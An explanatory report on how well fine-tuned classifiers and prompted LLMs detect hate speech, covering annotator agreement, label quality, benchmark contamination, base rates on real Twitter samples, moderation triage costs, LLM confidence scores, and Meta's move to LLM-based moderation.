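Most of the 91% agreement comes from harmless posts that nobody would flag. If we treat A's labels as correct and score B as a detector, B's precision and recall are both 55/100, so its F1 is only 0.55. Macro-F1 is 0.75 because B does very well on the harmless posts.

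A model that scores 0.55 against A's labels may therefore be no worse than a second person doing the same job. A model that scores 0.80 has probably learned A's own habits, such as how A treats sarcasm, since another person with the same instructions couldn't come close to that score. A fine-tuned classifier can learn these habits from A's other labels, which a zero-shot LLM isn't given.

Most data sets use a majority vote of three or more people, which makes the labels steadier. Suppose a third annotator also flags 100 posts and shares 55 with each of the others, and that all three flag 40. Another 45 posts have exactly two votes, so the majority label is "hateful" for 85 posts. Each annotator flagged 70 of those 85, along with 30 posts that nobody else flagged, which gives an F1 of 0.76 against the majority. Part of the rise from 0.55 comes from each annotator's own vote counting towards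 the majority, so a fourth person who hadn't voted would usually score lower.

The vote also doesn't show how many labels are in doubt. One of the three annotators considered 45 of the 85 "hateful" posts harmless, but missing one of these lowers a detector's score as much as missing an open threat.

Majority votes remove many individual mistakes, but they keep any labelling habit that most of the annotators share. Random mistakes in the test labels lower every detector's score without particularly favouring LLMs or fine-tuned classifiers, whereas shared habits favour a detector trained on labels that reflect the same habits.

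The direction of the disagreements can help to distinguish random errors from different thresholds for hate speech. Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones on the 7,838 machine-written texts in HateBenchSet. The labels differed on 1,066 texts. The model labelled 748 of these as hate when the annotators had not, and the reverse happened 270 times. Random errors alone would probably be more evenly split in a set with similar numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so the model and the annotators seem to have used different thresholds.

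### A panel of models against a majority of people

LLMs can appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues had three people label each of 400 texts, some clear and some doubtful, to check the labels from their panel of four LLMs and two moderation tools. The panel agreed with the human majority on 87% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.73, while the average kappa between two people was 0.41.

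This doesn't show that the panel was more reliable than a person, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. A fairer comparison would score each person against the majority too. All three people agreed on 281 texts, and one person was outvoted on each of the other 119. The average person therefore matched the majority on 90% of the texts, slightly more often than the panel did. The panel no longer appears more reliable on this comparison, although the people's figure is inflated because their own votes helped form the majority.

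The kappa of 0.41 may also be too low. If three people were unanimous on 281 of 400 texts, pairs of them agreed on 80% of the texts on average. The panel's published scores imply that the human majority called about 61% of the texts hateful. With that split, 80% agreement should give an average kappa above 0.5.

The panel did much better on unanimous labels than on disputed ones. It matched 276 of the 281 unanimous labels but only about 72 of the 119 disputed ones, or 61%, where a coin toss would have matched about half.

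LLMs wrote all 400 texts as short monologues expressing a character's views about a named group. Such texts state their target and attitude more plainly than many real posts do. All four LLMs on the panel were among the eight models that Zhang and colleagues used to write the texts, which may have made them easier for those four to judge.

### Labels as opinions and labels as rules

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own opinions, so disagreement is part of the result. A sociologist studying attitudes needs this kind. A platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply a written rule. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied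 the rule or that the rule is unclear.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
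| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking people for their opinions. People given one apparently fell back on their own views, much as LLMs still apply their usual criteria for hate speech when a prompt contains a one-sentence definition. The detailed guidelines produced far higher agreement, though this shows only that people applied them consistently, not that the guidelines were good.

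Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of most data sets neither encouraged nor prevented annotators' personal judgement. A detector's score on such a data set is hard to interpret. It doesn't measure how well the detector follows a policy, because the annotators weren't consistently following one, or how well it matches public opinion, because three or five annotators aren't a representative sample.

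When annotators rely on their own judgement, their labels depend partly on who they are. Röttger and colleagues summarise findings that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. The amount of disagreement also depends on the content. People in eight countries disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country they considered support for mass murder very harmful.

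An LLM may therefore agree with some groups more than others, though the pattern isn't stable. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) compared LLM labels for offensiveness with those from different groups of annotators. GPT-4o mini's agreement with different ethnic groups ranged from 0.39 to 0.47 in one data set and from 0.41 to 0.66 in another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLMs tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing annotators with LLMs can hide meaningful disagreement about hate speech.

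### How much the training labels matter

Poor labels can also harm the detector itself. In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on labels from five groups of people to see which groups' labels helped. The texts were 494 comments in German from two Swiss newspapers, including some that moderators had hidden or deleted. At least three people from each group labelled every comment, and the researchers used each group's majority label.

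The table shows how well people within each group agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is read in much the same way as kappa.

| Group | People | Harmful or not | Hate, toxic or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained research assistants | 3 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Activists from a women's rights organisation | 107 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Crowd workers from Prolific | 53 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Citizen scientists | 24 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
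| Crowd workers from Appen | 17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

"Toxic" here means harmful language that doesn't target a group. To judge the labels' accuracy, three of the study's authors labelled every comment separately. They agreed on nearly 80% (an alpha of 0.73) and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Umansky and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 or 250 of the comments, using the same comments for every group of labellers so that only the labels differed. The next table gives F1 against the experts' labels.

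| | Harmful or not | Hate, toxic or neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best fine-tuned version | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Research assistants | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Only the research assistants' labels reliably improved the model. The research assistants were also the only group more accurate than zero-shot GPT-4o-mini. The citizen scientists' labels hardly changed the model. The activists rarely flagged a harmless comment but missed many harmful ones. Training on their labels made the model more precise, but it also missed more harmful comments, so its F1 fell below the zero-shot score.

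The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4o-mini caught 226 of the 238 harmful comments, but 106 of its 332 flags were wrong. Training on a few hundred good labels evidently made it flag less readily.

The best fine-tuned model did only about as well as the research assistants, which suggests that the quality of its training labels limited it. However, a gain of four points on fewer than 500 comments is close to the margin of error. The study also measured quality as agreement with three of its authors, so the activists' labels might have looked better if the women's rights organisation had set the standard.

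These results complicate comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted models. If a team trains a classifier on crowd labels and tests it on expert ones, an LLM may win because the classifier learned the crowd's mistakes. If the same crowd labeled both the training and test data, the classifier scores higher by reproducing any consistent mistakes in those labels.

### Predicting the spread of opinions

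Researchers can avoid choosing a single correct label by scoring a detector against the whole range of human answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had one task to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label and another to predict the label that a particular annotator would choose.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that LLMs prompted with examples could predict individual annotators' labels, and that combining these predictions gave competitive estimates of the share of annotators who chose each label. They also considered RoBERTa models trained directly on these shares promising.

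Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two approaches on the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of labelled posts from the social network Gab. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on thousands of posts to predict the share of annotators who called each one hateful. They also gave the annotation guidelines to LLMs with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and asked them to predict the same share. The table compares DeBERTa with the best result from 30 combinations of LLM and prompt.

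| Measure | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual disagreement | 0.554 | 0.461 |
| Average error in the share, random posts | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Average error in the share, most disputed posts | 0.256 | 0.170 |
| F1 on the majority label, random posts | 0.495 | 0.553 |

DeBERTa was better at predicting which posts people would disagree about, while the best LLM was better at predicting the majority label. Choosing the best of 30 results favours the LLMs, so DeBERTa's lead is probably real and the LLM's lead is less certain.

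The LLM's success on the most disputed posts is less impressive than it looks. The minority made up between a third and half of the annotators on each of these posts, so a program that always answered "50%" would be wrong by at most 0.167, less than the best LLM's average error.

Models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models on disputed items. They did better in only 18% of comparisons across the study's five data sets, which also covered emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Ni and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that the reasoning models usually wrote as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step usually improved their predictions.

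LLMs nearly always predicted disagreement better when asked what share of people would call a post hateful than when they labelled the post ten times and the share of "hateful" labels was used as the estimate. An operator who wants to send contested posts to human moderators would therefore do better to ask for the share directly.

### Test posts in the training data

Even perfect labels could give a misleading result if an LLM had already seen them, which is possible with any public benchmark. Edman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. A model may have seen only the test posts, which is very likely for tweets, or the posts with their labels, which would be more serious but is harder to detect.

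In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much seeing the answers in training can raise a model's test score. The 2,048 test tasks involved database queries and short Python programs. Each had four possible answers, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model, showing each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by 2.8 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded or restructured.

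A gain of that size would matter in many comparisons between LLMs and classifiers, but it may not carry over to hate speech. Singh repeated each answer 64 times in a short round of extra training, whereas a benchmark may appear only once or twice among the trillions of words in an LLM's ordinary training data. Singh's models also couldn't work out the answers, so they started at the 25% expected from guessing. By contrast, an LLM can usually label an obviously hateful post correctly without having seen it before.

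An older text-classification experiment found little extra benefit from adding test labels to the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) describes small GPT-2 models trained from scratch with and without the test material. Their accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews was 48% with no contamination, 55% when the training data included the test reviews, and 51% when it also included their labels. All three scores are close to chance, so these models were too weak to show what a modern LLM could remember.

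Casanova and colleagues tested current LLMs for signs of memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a post and measuring how closely its continuation matched the rest. Within a data set, the models were no more accurate at classifying the posts they reproduced more closely. This is evidence against a large benefit from having seen the posts in training, but the test can't detect a model that has memorised a post's label without its wording.

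Contamination also doesn't seem to raise scores much on HateXplain. Its labels have been public since about 2021, but GPT5-mini and Jev scored only 41 and 51 out of 100 zero-shot. A model that had memorised many of the labels should have done better. Contamination more plausibly explains unusually high scores, such as Llama 3's on HateCheck when given no definition.

Any benefit from contamination would mostly go to the LLMs. Google pre-trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, so BERT probably hadn't seen labelled tweets before fine-tuning. Contamination might therefore explain an LLM's narrow win on an old public data set, but it can't easily explain a classifier's win. Edman and colleagues argue that it shouldn't distort their comparison of HIPPO with GPT5-mini, because GPT5-mini is probably at least as contaminated as the Qwen model behind HIPPO. A platform can avoid the problem by testing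 both kinds of detector on its own recent, unpublished moderation decisions.

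## What happens at the true frequency of hate on a platform?

Hate speech is so rare on a large platform that most of the posts even a good detector flags are not hateful. When researchers tested detectors on random samples of tweets, none was accurate enough to remove posts without human review. But moderators could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading the 3% that the best classifiers scored highest. Prompted LLMs are harder to use for this kind of ranking because their scores are coarse or missing.

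### The arithmetic of rare posts

Tonneau and colleagues estimated in 2026 that an average of 0.29% of tweets across eight languages are hateful. At that rate, a million posts include 2,900 hateful ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,610 | 290 | 2,900 |
| Harmless | 19,942 | 977,158 | 997,100 |
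| Total | 22,552 | 977,448 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 22,552 posts flagged, 2,610 are hateful, a precision of 11.6%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. The platform has 344 harmless posts for every hateful one, so even a small error rate on harmless posts produces more false flags than there are hateful posts.

Precision equals *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*), where *π* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. With recall fixed at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.26% for half the flags to be right, and to 0.03%, or about one harmless post in 3,400, for 90% to be right. Raising the threshold would lower the false-positive rate, but also the recall.

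This problem is hard to see from accuracy alone. The detector labels 98.0% of the posts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label 99.7% correctly. The first detector would also flag almost eight times as many posts as are actually hateful.

On benchmarks, many models wrongly flag far more than 2% of harmless posts. Zephyr, one of the small LLMs that Kotte tested on HatEval, flagged 24% of the harmless tweets and caught 68% of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, those rates would give a precision of 0.8%. Precision on a real platform would probably be higher, because most ordinary tweets look nothing like hate, whereas many harmless tweets in a hate speech data set do. A benchmark therefore can't show how many false alarms a detector would raise on a platform. Measuring that requires a random sample of posts, which must be large because hate is so rare.

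### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. From these, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. They then added 15,000 tweets for each group, favouring those with more likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000.

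Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.50. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful. The review made the labels more consistent, but it gave extra weight to one person's reading of the policy and couldn't recover hate that all three annotators had missed.

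For each language, the researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded public classifiers, along with Perspective. Perspective's score for attacks on identity had the highest average precision in all eight languages. The table shows its results on the random samples. The last column divides average precision by prevalence, because a random ordering would have an average precision roughly equal to prevalence.

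| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Times better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 87 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 32 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 49 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 57 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 197 |

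Average precision is almost three times as high in French as in English, but hate is also three times as common in French, so the ranking is about equally good in both languages compared with a random ordering. The ranking is poor in Turkish, partly because Perspective doesn't support the language. The one Turkish classifier in the test did even worse.

These figures are rough, especially for Portuguese, whose sample has only 32 hateful tweets. They also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose the best classifier and measured it on the same tweets. Even so, no threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall. Offensive tweets were the largest source of false alarms.

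With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-5.1 also reached high recall only at very low precision. The prompt may have made this worse because it defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Some of GPT-5.1's false alarms may therefore have been correct under the prompt's definition.

The classifiers were not trained on these tweets, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuning outperforms large language models at the true frequency of hate. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, so it also has no average precision to compare with Perspective's.

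The earlier HateDay study, also by Tonneau and colleagues, did calculate average precision for two prompted LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. In English they scored 0.046 and 0.035, while the best open-source classifier scored 0.090 and Perspective scored 0.101. Perspective also beat both LLMs in the other seven languages. But both LLMs were small models from 2024, and the labels included attacks on political groups, which Perspective's score may not be designed to detect.

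HateDay reports average precision of 0.87 on HateCheck, 0.40 on academic data sets and only 0.09 on random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because hateful posts are much rarer among random tweets. Around 70% of HateCheck's posts are hateful, so a random ordering would score about 0.70 there, but only about 0.007 on HateDay's tweets. The drop is often used as a warning against trusting benchmarks, and it fairly reflects how many more false alarms a moderator would see, but it exaggerates how much worse the detectors are at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

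Twitter removed little of this hate. When Tonneau and colleagues checked again after five months, 80% of the hateful tweets in the random language samples were still online. After adjusting for differences between tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points. Users had probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, so Twitter may have removed less than 20% of the hateful tweets.

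### Using the ranking for triage

A detector that is too inaccurate to delete posts automatically can still help moderators choose which posts to review. In the same study, about half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. For every million tweets, that would be 32,000 tweets to review, about 1,450 of them hateful. Moderators would find one hateful tweet in every 22 they read, compared with one in 345 if they read at random. Most of the tweets they read would still be harmless, but none would be removed because of its score alone.

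Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much this kind of triage could achieve.

1. The best classifier for the language gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program multiplies the score by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. This moves tweets that are spreading quickly up the list.
3. Moderators read from the top. Each reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read every tweet, so 300 moderators get through 80,000 tweets a day.
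4. They remove every hateful tweet they read. The benefit is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to the removed ones.

The researchers estimated Twitter's staffing from moderator numbers published in 2023, assuming 31% of the work concerned hate speech. With that many moderators, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. It reduced exposure meaningfully in English, French and German, but almost not at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

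Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. These estimates depend heavily on how fast moderators read and how many of them check each tweet.

| Moderators per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators needed to prevent 80% of exposure | Cost, share of revenue | Cost of finding 80% of hateful tweets |
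|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Preventing most exposure to hateful tweets is cheaper than finding most of the tweets, because few people see most of them. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while 11% received 80% of the engagement. For English alone, under the slowest assumptions, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue, while finding 80% of hateful tweets would cost 8.2%. German is an exception, where preventing 80% of exposure would cost $21 million and finding 80% of hateful tweets would cost $14 million.

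The researchers conclude that hate persists because platforms put too few resources into moderation, not because the technology is inadequate. They point out that moderation costs for English and German are well below the maximum fines under British law and the German law then in force. The conclusion is plausible for those languages, but the simulation makes several generous assumptions.

The simulation's most important limitation is that it uses the first ten minutes of engagement both to rank the tweets and to measure how much exposure moderation prevents. On a real platform, that engagement would have happened before the moderators saw the list, so the actual benefit depends on how well early engagement predicts later views and how quickly moderators reach each tweet. The simulation also assumes that moderators make no mistakes, although the study's annotators often disagreed.

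The cost estimate could be too high or too low. Having three people read every tweet probably makes it too high, since platforms often use one. But it covers only wages, not management, training or equipment. It also comes from one day of text posts, and a few widely shared tweets accounted for much of the engagement.

### Getting a usable score from an LLM

To triage flagged posts, moderators need a score for each one, which a plain yes-or-no prompt doesn't provide. If an LLM produced the 22,552 flags in the first table and moderators had time to read only 5,000, they would have to choose at random and would find about 580 hateful posts.

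Asking the model how confident it is offers only a limited remedy, because LLMs tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. It gave only eight different confidence values on the whole data set, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

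This leaves large gaps between the available thresholds. An operator could set aside the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the operator would have to use the next threshold, which sets aside 39.7%.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found the same problem in nine LLMs on three yes-or-no tasks. The LLMs' stated confidence usually ranked answers well once it was converted to a probability of "yes", so that a "no" with 95% confidence became 5%. But it took a median of only six distinct values. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six cases tested, because the extra digits were noise.

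Coarse scores would matter even more for hate speech. If moderators had time to review only the top 0.5% of posts, but the model gave its highest score to 2%, they would again have to choose among those posts at random. Neither study tested hate speech or any other rare category, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Several methods give finer scores.

- The operator can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that does this for the violation label and sets the threshold on labelled posts to meet a target for precision or recall. However, seven of the nine models in the study by Sun and colleagues did not reveal these probabilities.
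- Merdjanovska and colleagues combine the two signals. If the model writes "95", they look at the probability of every digit it could have written in each place and take the average. Suppose the first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 8 with 0.3, and the second is 5 with 0.6 and 0 with 0.4. The score is then 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 0.6 × 5 = 90. This produced between 630 and 2,227 different values per data set, but it also needs access to token probabilities.
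- The operator can query the model ten times with different questions and train a small model to combine the answers. Sun and colleagues got a median of 228 levels this way. It costs ten times as much, needs labelled examples, and ranked answers better than a single stated confidence in only 4 of 25 comparisons.

A finer-grained score isn't necessarily well calibrated. The digit-averaging method left the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 23 percentage points, the same as for plain stated confidence. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which one is better can depend on the measurement method, even for identical outputs.

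Even perfect calibration on a benchmark would not carry over to a platform where hate is much rarer. Suppose half of a benchmark's posts are hateful, and 90% of the posts with a score of 0.9 are hateful. Because the benchmark is evenly split, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds of hate by 9. On a platform where 0.29% of posts are hateful, the odds for a random post are about 1 to 344, so the odds for a post with that score are about 9 to 344, a probability of 2.6%. A post would need a benchmark score of about 0.997 to have an even chance of being hateful on the platform.

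This calculation assumes that hateful posts look the same in both places and that harmless posts do too, which is only roughly true. The correction doesn't change the order of the posts, so triage can work without it. It matters when an operator wants to delete posts above a fixed probability, or when a researcher adds up probabilities to estimate how much hate there is.

### Speed and cost

A platform has to score every post before it can rank them. The 375 million tweets and retweets in the Twitter data average about 4,300 a second. In the PersonaHate study, Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of different detectors. They ran the local models on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and sent requests to the commercial LLMs from 16 parallel workers.

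The last column below is calculated from their total costs. They don't give the number of posts beside those totals, but the running times imply about 71,000.

| Model | Posts per second | Time or price for a million posts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3,500 | 5 minutes on one processor |
| DeBERTa-v3, 184 million parameters | 520 | 32 minutes on one processor |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 6 hours on one processor |
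| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | $7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4 | $1,600 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | $18 |

DeBERTa was 96 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6, and its average F1 on four benchmarks was only about one point lower. Nine processors running DeBERTa, or two running RoBERTa, could keep up with Twitter's average traffic, with some more for busy periods. Claude Opus 4.6 would need about 800 copies of the researchers' set-up, or nearly 13,000 simultaneous requests, to handle the same average traffic.

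The ratio of 96 depends on the set-up. More parallel workers would make a commercial LLM faster, up to the provider's limit. Software also affects speed. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, handled only 5.2 posts a second, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B handled 16.5 on the same kind of processor.

Price is a more reliable guide, and it varies far more between LLMs than speed does. Checking 375 million posts daily with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $590,000 a day, or $216 million a year, which is more than half the simulated wage bill for preventing 80% of exposure to hate. With GPT-4o-mini, it would cost about $7,000 a day, or $2.5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of human review.

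So cost rules out the most expensive LLMs for checking every post, but not LLMs in general. A platform could also save money by skipping retweets, which repeat text it has already checked. However, the researchers' prompt contained only a one-sentence definition and asked for a one-word answer, so including a full policy or asking for reasoning would cost more.

### Small models that filter for large ones

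A cascade uses a cheap model to decide which posts an expensive one should examine. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes one for video platforms with hundreds of millions of uploads a day. A small model filters out the low-risk videos, and an LLM that can process images and text judges the rest. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, supports a similar division of work. The strongest models, such as GPT-5, tended to score highest, but mid-sized ones did well enough to handle most routine posts at much lower cost.

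The Twitter simulation gives an idea of how a cascade might work for hate speech. Moderators in the simulation had to read about 7 million tweets a day, roughly 7% of the original tweets in the eight languages, to find 80% of the hateful ones. A classifier that passed that share on to a language model would reduce a million posts to 70,000, of which 2,320 would be hateful. Sending 7% of Twitter's daily traffic to Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $41,000 a day, compared with $590,000 for all of it.

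If the LLM caught 90% of the hateful posts it received and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, its precision would be 61%, compared with 11.6% without the filter. But the filter passes on the harmless posts that most resemble hate, so the LLM would probably flag more than 2% of them. If it flagged 10%, precision would fall to 24%. None of the studies described here measured this false-positive rate on a random sample of posts, although it largely determines whether a cascade is worth building.

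Either way, the cascade would find only 72% of the hate, because the LLM never receives the 20% of it that the filter discards. The cascade would probably miss much of the politely worded hate that Perspective often fails to flag and larger LLMs recognise better. A platform can reduce these losses by passing more posts to the LLM, which costs more, or by sending it a random sample of the discarded posts to see what the filter is missing.

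Human reviewers can form a third stage. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a method that trains a second model to estimate, from an LLM's output, whether its decision is likely to be wrong. The system then compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of human review. If a moderator is paid $20 an hour and reads 100 posts an hour, each review costs 20 cents. If a platform valued the harm from a missed hateful post at $5, it would be worth reviewing any unflagged post with more than a 4% chance of being hateful. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a score of about 0.935 on a balanced benchmark corresponds to that 4% chance, so a platform that took benchmark scores at face value would send far too many posts to its moderators.

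## What is known about language models that already moderate platforms?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing many of its human reviewers with LLMs. It says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, but some employees say the models misunderstand nuance and remove harmless posts. Neither Meta's figures nor the employees' accounts include an error rate for hate speech or a comparison with fine-tuned classifiers.

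### How Meta gave LLMs more of the work

Meta first used LLMs for jobs in which a mistake did limited harm. In January 2025 it announced that it would use them for a second opinion on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). It also used them early on to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure the posts broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Taking a post out of the queue by mistake can leave hate speech online, but it can't remove a harmless post.

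On March 19, Meta (2026) announced a much larger change, in which "more advanced AI systems" would take over more of its enforcement during the next few years and it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that Meta built these systems on large language models. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as ruling on appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement included some early test results.

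| Area | Result reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| Login scams | Stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as many violations as people, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Celebrity impersonation | Cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% |
| Scam ads and other serious violations | Cut views by 7% |

None of these results is about hate speech, and some of the tasks are quite different from detecting it. For example, whether an account really belongs to a celebrity is a matter of fact rather than judgement.

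Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. But a model can process a language without moderating content in it accurately, and the announcement includes no accuracy figures by language.

By June 2026, LLMs had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of requests for some types of violation by the end of the year. These figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). They are shares of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all moderation decisions.

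heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives more detail from the same report. Meta had been using Google's Gemini and trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. It then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The training on past decisions suggests that these are fine-tuned LLMs, which have had a chance to learn Meta's habits as well as its written policy. Their results are therefore weak evidence about zero-shot prompting.

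Insiders told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the models improved quality.

### What employees and users have reported

According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the models often failed to understand nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that broke no rules. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, and that one employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. In June, an insider had already complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*).

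Employees may well see failures that a company-wide average hides, such as poor performance in a language with few users. But they gave no counts, and people inside a company tend to hear about the decisions that went wrong. Part of the problem they describe comes from the staff cuts. A mistake does more harm when the user can't reach anyone who can reverse it, but that doesn't show that the model makes more mistakes than the reviewers did.

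Several public errors in autumn 2026 are even weaker evidence about LLMs. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a model misjudging what a post meant.

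In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". Meta blamed technical errors. Translation errors like this could cause wrong moderation decisions if a system translated posts before judging them, but Wallace doesn't report that Meta's moderation models work this way.

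### What the 13% and 10% could mean

Meta told the Guardian that its reviews were not biased and that users could appeal. It also said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. Both numbers are relative, so they could be true at very different levels of accuracy. The table shows two invented examples, each with 200 violating posts and 800 harmless ones, assuming that a "mistake" means removing a harmless post.

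| | Careful reviewers | LLM compared with them | Careless reviewers | LLM compared with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed, of 200 | 180 | 198 | 100 | 110 |
| Harmless posts removed, of 800 | 20 | 17 | 100 | 87 |
| Precision | 90% | 92% | 50% | 56% |
| Recall | 90% | 99% | 50% | 55% |

Two LLMs could both make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, yet one could be an excellent moderator while the other missed almost half of the violations and was wrong in nearly half of its removals. Only the absolute error rates would show which of them is closer to Meta's system.

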